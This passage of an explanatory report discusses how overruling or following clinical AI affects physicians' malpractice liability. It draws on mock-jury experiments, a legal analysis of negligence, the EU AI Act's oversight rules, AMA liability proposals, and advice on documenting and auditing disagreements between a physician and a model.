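Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how such a warning affects potential jurors, in a study that *NEJM AI* published in 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the design. More than 1,300 members of the public considered two invented lawsuits against a radiologist, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions, one of which did not mention AI. For the brain bleed, these shares sided with the patient:

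| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its "normal" results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had contradicted the radiologist, again a higher share than when the two agreed (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*).

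The error rate in the table helped a radiologist who had agreed with the AI. Error rates also reduced the penalty for contradicting it, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. Bernstein suspects that many people think AI is always right, and that seeing its error rates corrects that belief.

Another reason to give jurors the error rate is that they see only a case in which the AI was right and the patient came to harm. In the German screening study PRAIM, fewer than one in ten of the AI's prompts led to a cancer diagnosis, so a radiologist who rejects such prompts will usually be rejecting false alarms. Women whose false alarms were rejected have no reason to sue, so juries don't hear about their cases.

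Participants in these simulated cases read a written scenario, whereas a real jury hears witnesses and deliberates. Bettelheim reports that there are few established precedents on how AI changes malpractice liability. Real verdicts are also hard to study because most malpractice claims are settled, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The percentages therefore don't reliably predict how often radiologists would lose. The difference between the versions is better evidence because participants were randomly assigned to them.

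### Reading the scan twice

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a second experiment by the same group, in which 282 people read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a drug that made the bleeding dangerous and suffered irreversible brain damage. Of the 142 participants told that the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 (74.7%) sided with the patient. Of the 140 told that the radiologist read it once without the AI and again with it, 74 (52.9%) did.

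The 52.9% is close to the result in the first study when nobody mentioned AI, so the extra reading may remove most of the penalty for contradicting the AI. But the radiologist in the second version both read the scan twice and formed an opinion before seeing the AI's, and either could have impressed the jurors. It is also unknown whether reading twice would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

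The patient suffered the same harm in both versions, because the radiologist made the same mistake twice. A hospital could therefore adopt double reading, lower its legal risk and not prevent a single injury. (In the heart-sound experiment described earlier, answering before seeing the AI did not make people more accurate.)

The experiment also did not include a second clinician. A colleague who independently agreed with the radiologist might reassure jurors even more than a second reading did. But if the colleague agreed with the AI and the radiologist still overruled it, the patient's lawyer could show the jury two warnings instead of one.

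### Tests and opinions for legal cover

Bernstein worries that clinicians will respond with defensive medicine, meaning tests and treatment that protect the clinician from a lawsuit more than they help the patient. The formula for the treatment threshold shows how this could happen. Suppose a follow-up scan has a benefit of 19 units if the patient has the disease and a harm of 1 unit if not. The scan is worthwhile above a risk of 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. Now suppose the radiologist also counts a personal benefit of 20 units from avoiding a lawsuit over a disease the AI had flagged. The threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 19 + 20), or 2.5%. Patients with a risk between 2.5% and 5% then get a scan that does them more harm than good on average.

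Patients' need for reassurance, as well as fear of lawsuits, can lead to extra tests. For *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (2026), Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues interviewed 11 cardiologists and 20 patients in the Netherlands about software meant to show who does not need a heart scan. Many interviewees doubted that a low estimate of risk would reassure patients enough, and thought patients might choose the scan anyway.

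After a cardiac arrest, the legal pressure probably favours continuing treatment. A physician who stops treatment when a model predicts recovery risks a lawsuit over the death, and is less likely to be sued for continuing when the model predicts a poor outcome. This pressure may prevent some self-fulfilling prophecies, in which a patient dies because a prediction of a poor outcome led the physician to stop treatment. But a man who dreaded depending on others could also spend weeks on a ventilator because his physician feared a lawsuit.

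A physician can also ask for a second opinion mainly for legal protection. The colleague may then write "agree" without examining the patient, which adds no information. Worse, the physician may choose a colleague who is sure to agree, or ask informally and record the answer only if it helps.

### Does following the AI protect the physician?

The juries in Bernstein's studies judged missed diagnoses. Tacconelli and colleagues studied a choice of treatment, repeating an American experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, and extending it to Germany. Participants read about Ella, a patient with ovarian cancer who came to harm after receiving either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a non-standard one. The hospital's AI had recommended one of the two doses, and the physician had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants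 rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. The 2,808 people in the analysis included 248 German physicians, who stood in for court-appointed experts. These were the average ratings, arranged by the dose Ella received:

| Dose given | AI's advice | US public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
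| Standard | Other dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Same dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Other dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, which must be a misprint on a seven-point scale.)

Participants in all three groups rated a dose as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, whether or not it was the standard dose, though some of these differences were small enough to be due to chance. They gave the lowest ratings to physicians who departed from both the AI's advice and standard care. When the AI recommended the non-standard dose, participants considered it about equally reasonable to accept or reject the advice.

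Every average was above 4, the middle of the scale, so most people did not find even the least popular decision outrageous. These participants were more forgiving than Bernstein's, perhaps because a considered choice of treatment is easier to excuse than a missed bleed. The data are from 2023 and 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

This suggests that a physician who disputes a model's prognosis is safest when the reason for rejecting it is itself standard practice. For example, the European guidelines require two signs, so a physician who finds only one can cite the guidelines to justify continuing treatment despite a model's estimate of 15%.

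### Is it negligent to overrule a more accurate system?

Berz asks whether a doctor should be liable for rejecting the advice of a system that is more accurate than the average doctor. The article concerns systems that find patterns in medical data, not chatbots. Berz answers that greater average accuracy is not enough to make the doctor liable. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Negligence depends on whether this clinician acted reasonably with this patient, not on which method is right more often.
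2. A system that beats the average doctor may not beat this doctor, and it may do badly on patients unlike those in its training data.
3. A clinician can reasonably be expected to act on an output only if there are good grounds to trust it in this case.
4. Those grounds exist when the system is lawful and suitable for the patient, a body such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and the clinician can understand in clinical terms why it gave this output.
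5. Without those conditions, the clinician keeps the discretion to reject the output. With them, rejecting it requires a clinical reason.

Following the system is not automatically safe either. Berz imagines a clinician who stops investigating because a tool did not flag the patient's brain tumour. Relying on an endorsed tool would normally count as reasonable, but not if the patient fell outside its intended use or other findings contradicted it. When the consequences are grave and nobody can explain the output, the clinician may have a duty to investigate further.

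The second step is less convincing than it looks. Some doctors do outperform the system, but a doctor's belief that they are one of them is weak evidence, and hospitals rarely measure whether they are. This argument protects good clinicians from an unfair comparison, but it also lets poor clinicians avoid being judged fairly.

The demand for an explanation also seems too strict. Physicians prescribe drugs whose mechanism they cannot describe, because trials have shown that the drugs work. Berz accepts this for drugs but replies that the standards for validating AI are much weaker, which is an argument for better validation. If a hospital had shown that a model's estimates were well calibrated on hundreds of its own patients, it would be odd to excuse a physician for ignoring them just because they came without an explanation. Explanations also do little to help clinicians notice wrong outputs,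 as the experiments on misleading advice showed.

The rest of the argument gives sensible results for the man in the coma. A physician who relies on the later tests instead of the model's 15% estimate has a good defence, but one who withdraws treatment because of that estimate would be using the model for a purpose its developers ruled out.

Berz also considers several procedures for resolving a disagreement:

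- An algorithm could decide. This would be quick and consistent, but might miss what is unusual about the patient.
- A second physician could review the case.
- The clinician could tell the patient about both views and decide together with them. Berz doubts that patients can judge between rival experts.
- A hybrid procedure could combine an algorithm's analysis with a second medical opinion, which Berz thinks may be a practical compromise.
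- Hospitals could extend the methods they already use for disputes over a patient's best interests, such as peer review and ethics consultation, or set up standing panels of people from medicine, data science, law and ethics.

A second algorithm is a poor way to settle a disagreement if it makes the same errors as the first, and leading language models often make the same errors as one another. Patients may be poorly placed to settle a dispute about evidence, but they are the right people to ask when the dispute is about values. A standing panel would usually meet too late to help an individual patient in intensive care, but it could do more by looking for patterns in many past disagreements.

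### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and decide in any particular situation to disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Medical software counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most diagnostic AI. A commercial prognostic model would probably qualify too, because the EU's definition of a medical device covers prognosis.

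As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies them from 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028.

Article 14 makes it possible for a clinician to override a system but does not protect them from a negligence claim for doing so. The article also contains a two-person rule, though not for medicine. When a high-risk system identifies people remotely by biometric features such as their faces, at least two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

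Several federal and state rules in the United States govern the use of AI in health care, but they don't give a hospital physician an explicit right to reject a model's advice against the employer's wishes. A federal anti-discrimination rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms, according to the AMA (the American Medical Association, the country's largest physicians' group). Another federal policy requires developers of electronic health records to give users certain information about the AI in them. A California law on insurers lets only licensed clinicians deny care as medically unnecessary. A Texas law allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates.

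The AMA wants to change who pays when AI harms a patient. Its issue brief divided responsibility among physicians, developers and healthcare organisations (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The framework also targets indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). These clauses may require a customer to cover the vendor's legal costs.

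In November 2026, the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital or insurer requires physicians to use a product, the AMA thinks that organisation should be responsible for harmful errors. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screens for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors, and such a clause can leave the physician with the blame.

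The AMA represents physicians, so its position is unsurprising, but it is reasonable for cases in which physicians could not have checked the AI's inputs. It would help them less when they disagree with the model. If a physician rejects a model's correct warning of a bleed, the resulting harm comes from the physician's decision rather than the AI, so a liability shield for harm caused by AI might not apply. Depending on its wording, the shield could protect physicians who follow a wrong model but not those who overrule a correct one, which would give physicians another reason to defer to the model.

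**The AI Act, the US rules described here and the AMA's proposals do not require a second opinion when a clinician and a model disagree.** Kempt and Nagel's rule is an ethical proposal that a hospital may choose to adopt.

### What a record should contain

A physician who expects a lawsuit could weaken their defence by recording as little as possible about a disagreement. Berz describes *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, in which the court took a more favourable view of the claimant's evidence because the employer had failed to carry out required noise assessments. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, the court drew no such inference from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it. Missing records are therefore most harmful when someone was obliged to keep them, as the AI Act will oblige organisations to keep a high-risk system's logs.

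The note suggested for the team meeting already includes the separate estimates, the model's version and the main reason for the difference. A record that must also serve a court or an audit needs more:

- the values the model received, when it received them, and the outcome and date its estimate refers to
- who saw which estimates before giving their own
- why the clinician followed or rejected the output, including any reason that concerns the patient's wishes
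- whom the clinician consulted, what that person examined and any remaining dissent
- what staff did, and what they told the patient or family
- the later outcome, and whether staff had limited treatment before it

The physician's reason for following or overruling the model is the most important entry for a court, and the physician should write it before the outcome is known. It should be something another physician could check, such as "Model used first-hour data only; pupils now react and EEG shows none of the worst patterns", rather than "Model overruled, clinical judgement", which is nearly useless.

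The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. That is too short for working out who was responsible, because studies of recovery after cardiac arrest often measure outcomes after a year, and patients in England usually have three years to bring a claim.

### Finding faults in the model or in practice

Fixing data errors is probably the quickest way to improve. At the Cleveland Clinic, such errors explained about 8% of the disputed days that researchers reviewed. If a hospital finds the same error in several disputes, it can correct the data feed for every patient, including those on whom the model and the physician agreed.

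Judging the model's estimates is harder, because disputed patients are not typical. Suppose a hospital group finds 120 patients to whom a model gave about a 15% chance of recovery, all of whom continued treatment. In 40 cases the physician was more hopeful, and in the other 80 the physician agreed with the model. The table shows three invented results:

| | Recovered when physician was more hopeful | Recovered when physician agreed | Recovered overall |
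|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | 12 of 40 (30%) | 6 of 80 (7.5%) | 18 of 120 (15%) |
| Result B | 12 of 40 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 36 of 120 (30%) |
| Result C | 6 of 40 (15%) | 12 of 80 (15%) | 18 of 120 (15%) |

Auditors who looked only at the 40 disputes would find a 30% recovery rate in both A and B, and might conclude that the model was too pessimistic. In A, the model was well calibrated overall, but the physicians had information that it lacked. The hospital should find out what that information was and consider adding it to the model. In B, the model was too pessimistic, and the physicians wrongly accepted its estimate for the other 80 patients. In C, the physicians' greater optimism had no predictive value, so the fault more likely lies in how they form their prognoses.

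Real results would be less clear. A single hospital might need many years to collect 120 such patients, and small differences would mean little. The hospital should also count separately the patients from whom staff withdrew treatment, because their deaths do not show whether the model's estimate was right.

An audit can show that one physician rejects nearly every output, or that staff overrule the model more often for one group of patients than for another. The physician may be acting out of habit, or may be a specialist with unusual patients. The difference between patient groups may reveal bias in the model or in the staff. A manager who punishes physicians for disagreeing often will see fewer disagreements recorded, whether or not the physicians' judgement improves.
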